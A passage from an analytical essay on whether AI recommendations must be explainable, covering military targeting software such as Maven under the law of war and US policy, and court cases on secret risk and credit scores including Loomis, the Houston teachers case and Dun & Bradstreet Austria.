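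Learning from experience when to trust a system suits a weapon with a small, stable crew. It is harder with Maven, which has many users and changing models, because what users learn about one model may not hold for the next. Probation officers have a different difficulty. A defendant may reoffend long after the officer has closed the file, so the officer may never learn that the prediction was wrong.

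A handler's knowledge is also hard to pass on. He can act on it himself, but the commander and the investigator have to take his word for it. Wood assumes that armies act in good faith, test extensively and set their systems to err toward missing targets rather than hitting civilians. A reader who doubts any of these assumptions will want more than the handler's confidence.

### Whether people are black boxes too

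Human reasoning may be no easier to examine than a dog's. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues suspect that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. In *I, Black Box* (2019), Molly Kovite, a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and an Army Reserve lawyer, raises the same doubt about human decisions on the battlefield.

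Kovite describes an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to answer Tide when asked to name a laundry detergent. They explained that they liked the box or that their mothers used it, and none mentioned the words. Kovite also cites an experiment in which people defended choices they never made. The researchers secretly swapped photographs of two faces, and the participants noticed only a quarter of the time.

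Soldiers may do no better at explaining their decisions. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of American missiles was false, gave sensible reasons, including that five missiles were too few for an attack and that ground radar had not confirmed them. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, and Kovite thinks the feeling probably influenced his decision more than the reasons did. Before American forces struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, killing about 40 people, the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The man on the ground answered that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile, which assumed what the crew wanted him to check.

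Kovite still concludes that software able to explain itself could be easier to correct than a soldier, and she wants armies to have it. So although her evidence supports the premise about people, her conclusion goes against the argument that uses that premise. Kunduz arguably counts against that argument too, because the answer was circular and anyone listening closely could have noticed.

Newer experiments have found more accurate self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed in nine attributes. The participants then rated how much each attribute had influenced them. The average correlation between their ratings and the weights implied by their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would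 be a perfect match. Participants also estimated these weights more accurately than observers who had seen the same choices, so they were not simply inferring their reasons from what they had picked. Choosing a home is very different from approving a strike, but weighing several listed factors is more like sentencing than naming a detergent is.

A commander can also ask a human analyst what else the lorry might be, send him back to look, and replace him if he is often wrong. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, adds that people who give a reason tend to commit themselves to it. He imagines a model that predicts reoffending from a defendant's ethnicity, and a second program that wrongly attributes the predictions to age, which is correlated with ethnicity. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices. But a judge who gave age as her reason would expect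 lawyers to hold her to it in the next case, so she would tend to decide by age.

That makes her next decision more predictable, but her account of the last one may still be false, and an appeal court or an investigator will ask about the last one. Defenders of testing can point out that people are accountable for software too, including the commander who relies on it and the officials who bought it. But if those people cannot question the system, they are blamed for mistakes they had little means of avoiding.

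Scott Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants for the sake of argument that people are as opaque as machines, but still thinks machines need to be more transparent. His reason is that human opacity is stable and similar from person to person, whereas AI systems differ in their data, design and goals and change fast. A judge has had a lifetime to learn how witnesses go wrong, but has no such experience with a newly released model.

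### Good advice that nobody can follow

Suppose a system gives better advice than any person, but nobody can follow its reasons. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect commanders to receive such advice, because they think the most creative advice will also be the hardest to understand. A commander who refuses it may lose to an enemy who accepts it. Hill and Blair cite the Go program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol partly through a move that experts first took for a blunder. They also cite the American Civil War general Ulysses Grant, who abandoned his supply lines in 1863 to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and the plan succeeded.

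Vicksburg is a weaker precedent than it looks. Sherman understood Grant's plan and disagreed with it, which is a different problem from not understanding it. He also knew and trusted Grant, as Hill and Blair themselves say. Finally, people remember Vicksburg because the plan worked.

An Air Force experiment from autumn 2025 comes closer. It gave AI tools and military staff the same planning problems. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, against 48 per cent of the plans people made, and that the AI systems took under a minute while people took about 19. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that the problems lay outside the staff's normal training, that the winning company had reworked the briefing material so its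 software could process it, and that none of the tools was ready for operational use. The gap is still large, but the Air Force was able to grade the plans, so people could recognise a good one even if they had not thought of it and did not know how the software had produced it.

Where people cannot judge the plan itself, Hill and Blair would have several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem, as artillery units calculate firing data separately and fire only if the results match. The advice would go to the commander if the systems agreed, and human staff would find out why if they did not. How much this helps depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose a second system checks the 670 flagged people, with the same error rates as the first but unrelated mistakes. It will flag 162 of the 180 members and about 25 of the 490 others, so 87 per cent of the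 people flagged by both systems will be members. If it learned from the same data and makes the same mistakes as the first, it will flag all 670 again, and only 27 per cent will be members, as before.

A commander can properly follow a plan whose reasoning she doesn't understand if she can check what the plan will do. If the system advises her to leave a bridge undefended and move her fuel to a seemingly unimportant village, she can find out whether her units can get there, whom the move endangers, what she would lose if the system is wrong, and whether she can reverse the move after a day. If the risks are acceptable, the system's record may be reason enough to go ahead. A good record is not enough for choosing a target, because the law of war requires her side to verify what it attacks, and the record does not establish whether a particular building is a barracks.

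A judge has less room to rely on accuracy alone. Suppose a system has predicted reoffending better than any judge for ten years, and now recommends detaining a woman with a steady job and no convictions, for reasons nobody can discover. The judge can ask for a fuller report or a check for convictions under another name. If she finds nothing, the only reason she can give the woman is the system's record, which the woman cannot rebut with facts about herself. The judge could use the same output more freely to decide who gets extra reminders of court dates, since a mistake there would not deprive anyone of liberty. In sentencing, even a perfect forecast would not settle how much punishment the offence deserves.

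For a lawyer, advice of this kind is close to useless, because a brief has to persuade by its reasons.

A commander is freer than a judge to act on advice whose reasoning she cannot follow, but she will usually have weaker evidence that the advice is good. A county can check a bail tool against the outcomes of thousands of people it has released. An AI strategic adviser's record will come mostly from simulations, because the same campaign cannot be fought thousands of times, and a real enemy may adapt in ways the simulations left out.

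## What the law of war and military policy require

The law partly determines how far a commander may rely on advice she cannot understand. The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but both accept its basic targeting rules as customary law. No treaty on the conduct of war mentions explainability, so lawyers have to infer from duties that predate the software what a commander must know about an AI recommendation.

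### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the rule of distinction in Article 48 of the Protocol, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

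A commander has to know what a software label means before she can match it to these categories. "Missile launcher" is easy to match, because an enemy launcher is a military objective by its nature. "Resembles known operatives" is much harder, because resembling a fighter does not make a man a lawful target. A Lavender score measured roughly this resemblance, if the officers' account is right.

She also needs the system's error rate in similar cases, because the Protocol requires her to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The Protocol sets no threshold for doubt. But if most of the people a system flags do not belong to the armed group, as in the earlier screening example, then under any plausible reading of the rule the flag alone cannot justify an attack.

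Proportionality, also in Article 51, rules out attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Software can estimate either side of this comparison. Suppose a program reports two civilians near the lorry because it counted the phones active there at three in the morning. By noon the road may be a market, so the commander has to know how and when the program counted. If the software ranked the lorry fourth because of a priority she dropped last week, the ranking overstates the advantage. She must either find out what the ranking depends on or judge for herself how much losing the launcher would weaken the enemy. The treaty provides no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so a program that labels a strike "proportionate" has applied a weighting that somebody chose, and she should know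 who chose it.

Article 57 on precautions applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes both the targeting officer and the commander. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. If two targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians less. A list ranked by strategic importance can hide that choice, so the officer and commander need to know which targets and weapons the software passed over.

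Officers must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. An explanation of the AI's recommendation helps by showing them what to watch. An officer who knows that the label "launcher" depended on a lifting arm will see at once that the label is in doubt if the arm turns out to be a ladder.

Many states understand "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. A commander with two minutes therefore has to check less than one with a day. But an army that uses Maven will find it harder to argue that it had no time to check, because the software frees some of the time needed. The treaty does not settle whether a commander may choose a faster pace of strikes and then use that pace to justify not checking.

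### The reasonable commander

Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available to her at the time. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic devastated the Finnmark region of northern Norway because he wrongly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948 because the danger had looked real enough to him to justify the order. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia stated the standard more generally in its *Galić* judgment of 2003. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

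So if the lorry turns out to have carried pipes, the commander has not broken the law merely by being wrong. An investigator will want to know what she could have learned before the strike. The date on the satellite picture counts against her if it was on the screen, and the unit's tally of 11 wrong labels in 40 counts against her if she could have got it by asking. The model's tendency to react to shadows does not count against her if nobody had discovered it. What a well-informed officer knows changes over time, and by now it surely includes that such models can give wrong labels with high confidence.

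The less anyone knows about a system, the harder it is under this standard to fault a commander for trusting it, so an army could shield its officers by never counting the system's errors. The duty to verify limits this, because it requires commanders to seek information as well as use what they have. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review the legality of any new weapon, means or method of warfare, although lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only recommends targets. A state can also be responsible for an unlawful attack even when no officer is guilty of a crime.

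### Whether verification needs an explanation

RUSI's report on Gaza calls for both analyst and commander to understand how a model arrived at a target, which goes further than the text of Article 57. There is a respectable argument for the stricter standard. Verifying a claim means checking the grounds for it. An unexplained recommendation offers no grounds, only an assertion and perhaps a confidence figure that the same model computed. A commander who approves a strike on that basis has checked nothing, and so has not done everything feasible to verify the target.

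The reply is that Article 57 requires the analyst to verify the target, and she has done so if she watches the crew raise a launch tube, regardless of how the model picked the lorry. Armies have long treated informants the same way. If an informant refuses to say how he knows that a house contains rockets, and soldiers then see rockets being carried in, they don't need to find out how he knew. This reading fits Wood's view that armies should rely on testing and familiarity.

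The reply fits the treaty's wording better, but it requires officers to know more about the software than its supporters may expect. An officer cannot tell whether his second source is independent without knowing what the system has already used. If the software can readily provide a faithful explanation, reading it is feasible too, and an officer who skipped it would struggle to show that he had done everything feasible. The Protocol may therefore require officers to read an available explanation, although it does not require anyone to build a system that provides one.

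Independent checks may take fewer staff than one would expect. US forces struck about 340 targets a day in Iran. Checking each for half an hour would have taken 170 hours of work a day, or 17 analysts on ten-hour shifts, provided there were enough drones to observe the targets again.

Staff cannot solve the problem when there is nothing to see. If a system flags a man for his pattern of phone calls, film of him buying bread neither confirms nor refutes the flag. Because the pattern is the evidence, somebody needs an explanation of which calls raised the score and has to find out whether he had an innocent reason to make them. The 20-second check that Israeli officers described could not have shown whether a man was a fighter. Verification by other means is enough for a launcher in plain view, but a commander can hardly verify anything about a person whom software has picked out by his habits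 unless she knows what the score was based on.

### Directive 3000.09 and the software it leaves out

American policy uses the word "explainable", which the treaties do not. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires the technology and data behind autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel".

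The clause covers only technologies and data sources, not individual outputs, so a contractor could arguably comply by teaching people how a seeker generally recognises tanks, without giving them any way to find out why it chose a particular target. The directive does not say which personnel are relevant, and they might all be engineers. The requirement also varies with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A separate paragraph requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but its examples concern which actions the operator and the system each perform, and how to switch functions on and off.

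The larger gap is that the directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", and Maven is software that a headquarters uses to find and rank targets. Maven might still be covered, since the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that cues possible targets to an operator. But that definition covers only weapons, and a program running in an operations centre need not be part of one. Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, and a substantial change to the algorithms can mean that an approved weapon needs their approval again. The directive does not clearly require any of this when Maven gets a new model.

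*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that people still read the directive as a rule about drones and munitions, although the software that commands them increasingly makes the decision to kill. It proposes defining an autonomous weapon as any agent, including software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That would still leave out a tool that recommends a target and waits for a person to approve it, which is how the Pentagon describes its use of Maven. CSIS also suggests a broader definition that covers any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and only this one would include decision-support systems. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also calls for updating the definitions.

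Human Rights Watch (2023) also objected that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones. It criticised the main requirement, that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", because the directive does not define "appropriate".

Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But appropriate judgment does not require a person to approve each strike, and American policy does not prohibit weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. The official added that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command,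 "not within the software itself". This is legally sound, and it is a good reason to give those people the means to account for what the software recommended.

The Pentagon's AI ethics principles, adopted in 2020, apply to all its AI, including Maven. The principle headed "Traceable" requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it works. But enforcement is a problem. In October 2026 the GAO reported that Pentagon projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office that oversees responsible use had filled three of its ten posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

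### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. By early December there was no public report of a new version, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued the update without announcing it. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

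The memorandum hints at what an update might contain. It requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it never mentions explainability. The closest requirement is controllability, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor and correct a system's operation and outcomes. Someone could do that by counting misses, without learning what caused them. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing and evaluation. In effect, the White House has sided with those who would rely on tested performance, though the memorandum doesn't tell the Pentagon to delete the explainability clause.

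A different document may cover decision-support software. The memorandum orders a separate policy on AI in national security systems generally, also within 90 days, and a classified annex. Either could include a rule on explaining Maven's output, but the public would not see a rule in the annex.

A law passed in 2023 requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and give reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Senator Gallego (2026) has already written to the Pentagon about the update, asking among other things how it will balance rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy manipulates a system into causing friendly fire or civilian deaths. An explanation could help reduce that risk, because an officer who sees that a label depends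 on something easily faked, such as a painted outline, has reason to suspect a decoy.

Public rules also matter more now that the Pentagon accepts fewer limits from its suppliers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that early in 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company. The department is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

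### A bill that would require a second source

On 17 July 2026 two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House of Representatives. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, the bill would require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. For the first five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Missile defence would be exempt, presumably because there may not be time to check before a missile arrives.

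The bill thus treats verification by other means as enough. It would require an account of what someone checked independently, the last of the five questions a user should be able to answer, but no explanation of what influenced the output. In the lorry case, the analyst's review of film from a second drone would probably satisfy this requirement.

The test's effect would depend on what counts as a non-AI source. Software may have sharpened the second drone's film, translated the intercept or picked the two minutes of video that the analyst watched. Excluding all such material could rule out most modern intelligence. Under a looser reading, a commander could confirm one model's output with material that another model had selected. The test would also do little to help assess proportionality, since a source can confirm that the lorry is a launcher without showing who lives next door.

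The bill has been introduced but is not binding. Axios expected Congress to address military AI mainly through the annual defence policy bill, so the second-source rule could be voted on as part of that bill or be dropped without a vote. The Senate panel in the Arms Control Association's report has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

### Britain, NATO, the Red Cross and the UN

Official positions outside Washington differ in the systems they cover and in what people are supposed to understand.

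| Position | Systems covered | What it requires on explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Relevant personnel can explain the technologies and data sources |
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 (2024), applying principles from 2022 | Military AI generally | Relevant people appropriately understand systems and their outputs |
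| NATO, principles of responsible use (2021) | AI applications in defence | Applications are appropriately understandable and transparent |
| ICRC, position on autonomous weapons (2021) | Autonomous weapons | A ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
| Parties to the UN weapons convention in Geneva, guiding principles (2019) | Autonomous weapons | Nothing specific; humans remain responsible |

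Britain's policy comes closest to what a commander needs when she asks "Why this lorry?", because it mentions outputs and isn't limited to weapons. Designers are also expected to make systems understandable from the start. But the word "appropriately" lets the ministry decide how much understanding is enough, and a commander could understand in general what an output means without knowing what produced it.

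The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, compares the American standard of human judgment with the British standard of "appropriate human oversight" and treats them as different policies based on the same law. The difference could matter in a coalition. A British officer might receive a target from American software and be expected under British rules to understand an output that the American directive does not require anyone to explain.

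NATO is the only one of the five with a principle named for explainability, which it pairs with traceability. The alliance bought its own version of Maven in 2025, so the principle applies to the kind of software that the American directive seems to leave out. But the principles are government commitments with no test that an officer could apply to a particular recommendation, and NATO leaves much of the checking to its members.

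The ICRC's wording is the most demanding, but it concerns a weapon's effects. A commander might accurately predict what a missile will hit without being able to explain why the software suggested firing it. For decision-support systems, the ICRC has relied on existing law. It insists that people make the legal judgments and advises them to check outputs against a separate source.

UN members agree on little beyond the law that already binds them. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a General Assembly resolution affirming that international law applies throughout the life of military AI systems. Many governments want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, while the United States and Russia have long maintained that existing law is enough. A treaty limited to weapons that fire on their own might not cover systems that recommend targets to a human officer. Investigators of a strike such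 as the one on the school in Minab would still have to rely on Article 57, or the corresponding customary rule, to examine what the attack's planners had done to verify the target.

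## What courts and public authorities must explain

Courts and public authorities usually have to give reasons to the person whose liberty, job or money is at stake, and that person can use those reasons to challenge the decision. The law of war does not require a commander to explain a strike to the people it hits.

### Why the law demands reasons

A defendant who hears why a judge chose prison can understand the sentence, dispute a fact behind it and show an appeal court where the judge went wrong. American courts treat this as part of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The Supreme Court held in *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972) that people must get a hearing partly for fair play, but mainly because letting them respond can prevent mistakes. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), it added that fair procedure makes people feel that the government has treated them fairly.

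A plausible explanation may produce that feeling even if it is false, but only an explanation that accurately reflects how the system reached its recommendation helps a defendant find the mistake.

Appeal courts also need judges to explain their sentences. Judges have wide discretion over sentencing, so an appeal court can't replace a sentence just because it disagrees with it. In Wisconsin, it can overturn a sentence if the judge relied on something improper or did not explain the reasoning behind it. Without that explanation, the court can hardly tell what the judge relied on.

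### The secret score in *Loomis*

The best-known ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The presentence report, which corrections staff prepare for the judge, included COMPAS charts that rated him high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

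The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, the risk assessment, and Loomis's history, including his time under supervision. The two sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. The Wisconsin court thought his case was different because he had seen the scores, along with 21 questions and answers about his criminal record (12 arrests, for example), and could have corrected any wrong answers. He could also have argued that other facts showed the scores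 were wrong. The judge had no information about the tool that Loomis lacked.

The last of these reasons is weak. It shows that the judge had no information that was withheld from Loomis, but neither Loomis nor the judge could tell how much the 12 arrests had counted. A defence expert testified that the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The two sides also disagreed about how the tool used gender. The state thought it only compared men with men, while Loomis thought it might count being male as a risk factor. The court approved the use of gender without settling which side was right, on the ground that it made the scores more accurate.

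Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the subject, but her colleagues refused it.

The court did impose conditions. Any presentence report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge in writing that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how it weighs factors or determines scores;
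- the scores come from group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
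- the corrections department was meant to use COMPAS for decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and its developers did not design it for sentencing.

The report must also list the limits on using the score. A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. She may consider it when diverting low-risk offenders from prison or setting the conditions of probation. However she uses it, she must name other factors that independently support the sentence.

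A judge can learn from these warnings why to be careful with any COMPAS score, but not what produced the score in a particular case. A probation officer could meet every condition in *Loomis* without knowing what produced it either.

The ruling also fits poorly with the facts of the case. The trial judge had cited the risk assessment as a reason for refusing probation, which comes close to using it to decide on prison. He said at a later hearing that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and upheld the sentence. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. That distinction is hard to apply when a judge gives several reasons for a sentence and the score is one of them.

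### Teachers who could not check their scores

A federal court in Texas was less forgiving of secrecy the following year. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a "value-added" score, which compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with secret software. The district wanted at least 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective to leave, and in each of three school years between 20 and 25 per cent of them did.

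In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' union sued and the district asked for judgment without a trial. Judge Stephen Smith of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas refused to grant it on the union's main claim, that teachers could not meaningfully contest a dismissal based on a score they had no means of checking. The district had admitted that it did not audit the scores and that teachers could not reproduce their own. The union's expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much better access to the code than teachers had. Correcting one teacher's data would also have meant paying SAS to recalculate scores for the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's score.

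Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed for using cocaine. A laboratory had destroyed their urine samples, so the controllers could not get the samples retested. An appeal court held that a description of the laboratory's usual methods was no substitute for a retest. Houston's teachers had likewise received a general account of how the scores worked.

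The district argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to SAS's trade secrets. Smith agreed, but held that trade secrecy did not allow the district to violate its employees' rights. The company can keep its method secret, but a public body that cannot give people a fair chance to contest the resulting score has to stop basing such decisions on it.

The ruling was narrow. Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated the score correctly from the right data. He sided with the district on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". He also did not finally decide whether the district had broken the law, since the case was due to go to trial. The two sides settled that October. According to a union statement reposted by Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added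 scores that they could not independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston, because none of the district's contractors was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

A teacher facing dismissal could insist on checking a score even though a man facing prison could not. The courts would explain this by saying that COMPAS was only one factor in Loomis's sentence. Houston also called its score just one factor, but Smith didn't believe that a hearing officer could freely ignore the number by which the district defined an ineffective teacher. Loomis could also check the answers about his own record, while a teacher's score depended on the test results of thousands of students she had never taught.

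### Dun & Bradstreet and a phone contract

European law gives people a more direct right to an explanation. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet had found her a bad risk. She asked how the assessment had reached that result. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, but refused to say more, citing trade secrecy.

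The explanation lacked detail and was apparently false. It suggested that her credit was very good, yet the operator had received an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month. A Vienna court asked what the company had to tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

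In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a woman whose data a company had assessed had a genuine right to an explanation, mainly so that she could give her side and contest the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, clearly enough for her to understand which data it used and how. The explanation must therefore be faithful to the real assessment. If that assessment differed from the one she was shown, the company must explain the difference.

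An expert in Vienna had wanted the company to give CK its mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year to compare with hers. The judges held that a complex formula, or a description of every step, would not be enough by itself, because it would be neither concise nor intelligible to her. They suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. This is a counterfactual explanation, like telling Mr Hall that one fewer missed court date would have put him in the medium band. A statistician working for CK might still have preferred the formula, because it would let him check whether such a statement was true.

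The judges ruled that a company that considers the necessary information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. They also held that EU law rules out a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

| | *Loomis* | Houston teachers | *Dun & Bradstreet* |
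|---|---|---|---|
| What the person had received | The scores and 21 answers about his record | A score and a general account of the method | A score and a claim that her data had equal weight |
| What the court called for | Warnings to the judge, and independent grounds for the sentence | A real chance to check the score before losing a job over it | A clear account of how her data led to the result |
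| What happens to the trade secret | It stays secret | It stays secret, but the employer may have to stop using the score | A court or regulator sees it and decides what to disclose |

The European approach deals best with secrecy because it doesn't leave everyone ignorant or make an authority give up a useful tool. But it depends on a regulator with the skill and time to examine the software, and it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The judges read that phrase broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, explains that a score itself counts as an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. That reasoning does not automatically cover a judge who relies on a risk score, because the GDPR does not apply when police and other authorities process data to prosecute or punish crimes.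 A separate directive does, so a defendant in Vienna cannot simply rely on CK's victory.

### The EU AI Act and its new dates

Annex III of the EU's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, including tools that help police assess the risk that someone will offend, and tools that help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Two of the Act's articles concern explanation.

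Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. These requirements help the judge or police officer using the system, but they don't entitle the defendant to request anything.

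Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III (apart from those for critical infrastructure), and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even if the decision isn't solely automated, so it can cover a judge who reads a score and then makes up her own mind. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation and can't refer the person to the vendor. However, other laws can restrict the right, and it is weaker than the right in CK in one respect. A court might describe the system's role by explaining that a score of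 8 was one of three things it considered, without saying why the score was 8.

Neither article helps anyone an army has targeted, because Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of who operates them. If a police force used an army's targeting software to look for suspects, the exclusion would no longer apply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The National Law Review reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. Under the amended *Article 113*, those rules, including Article 14, apply from 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they form part of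 regulated products, such as medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not list Article 86 among the exceptions, so the right to an explanation formally exists already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. An authority that wanted to refuse a request today could argue that no system qualifies yet. Someone who needs an explanation before then would do better to rely on the GDPR, where it applies, or on national rules about giving reasons.

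### AI output as evidence

Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the tests for scientific evidence at a trial. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not have to decide this question because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, so a score can contribute to a prison sentence even if it would be inadmissible at trial.

In *AI in the Criminal Courts*, MacKenzie and Wallace (2026), a retired judge and a prosecutor, distinguish between using AI output as a lead and offering it as proof. Police may follow up a face-recognition match as they would a tip, but a prosecutor who offers the match to a jury as proof of identity must show that the method is reliable.

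Federal courts apply Rule 702 to expert testimony. A 2023 amendment clarified that the party calling an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not to meet the rule's requirements, including that the expert reliably applied a reliable method to the facts of the case. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision, judges consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. For a face match, the prosecutor would need the program's error rate on pictures as dark and grainy as the one in the case, because a good result on passport photographs would not be enough.

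None of this strictly requires anyone to explain why the program picked this face. MacKenzie and Wallace point out that judges can ask the *Daubert* questions without understanding the programming. In that respect the law of evidence favours tested accuracy. But they also argue that a defendant who cannot examine the code, the training data or the method has no meaningful way to confront the evidence against him.

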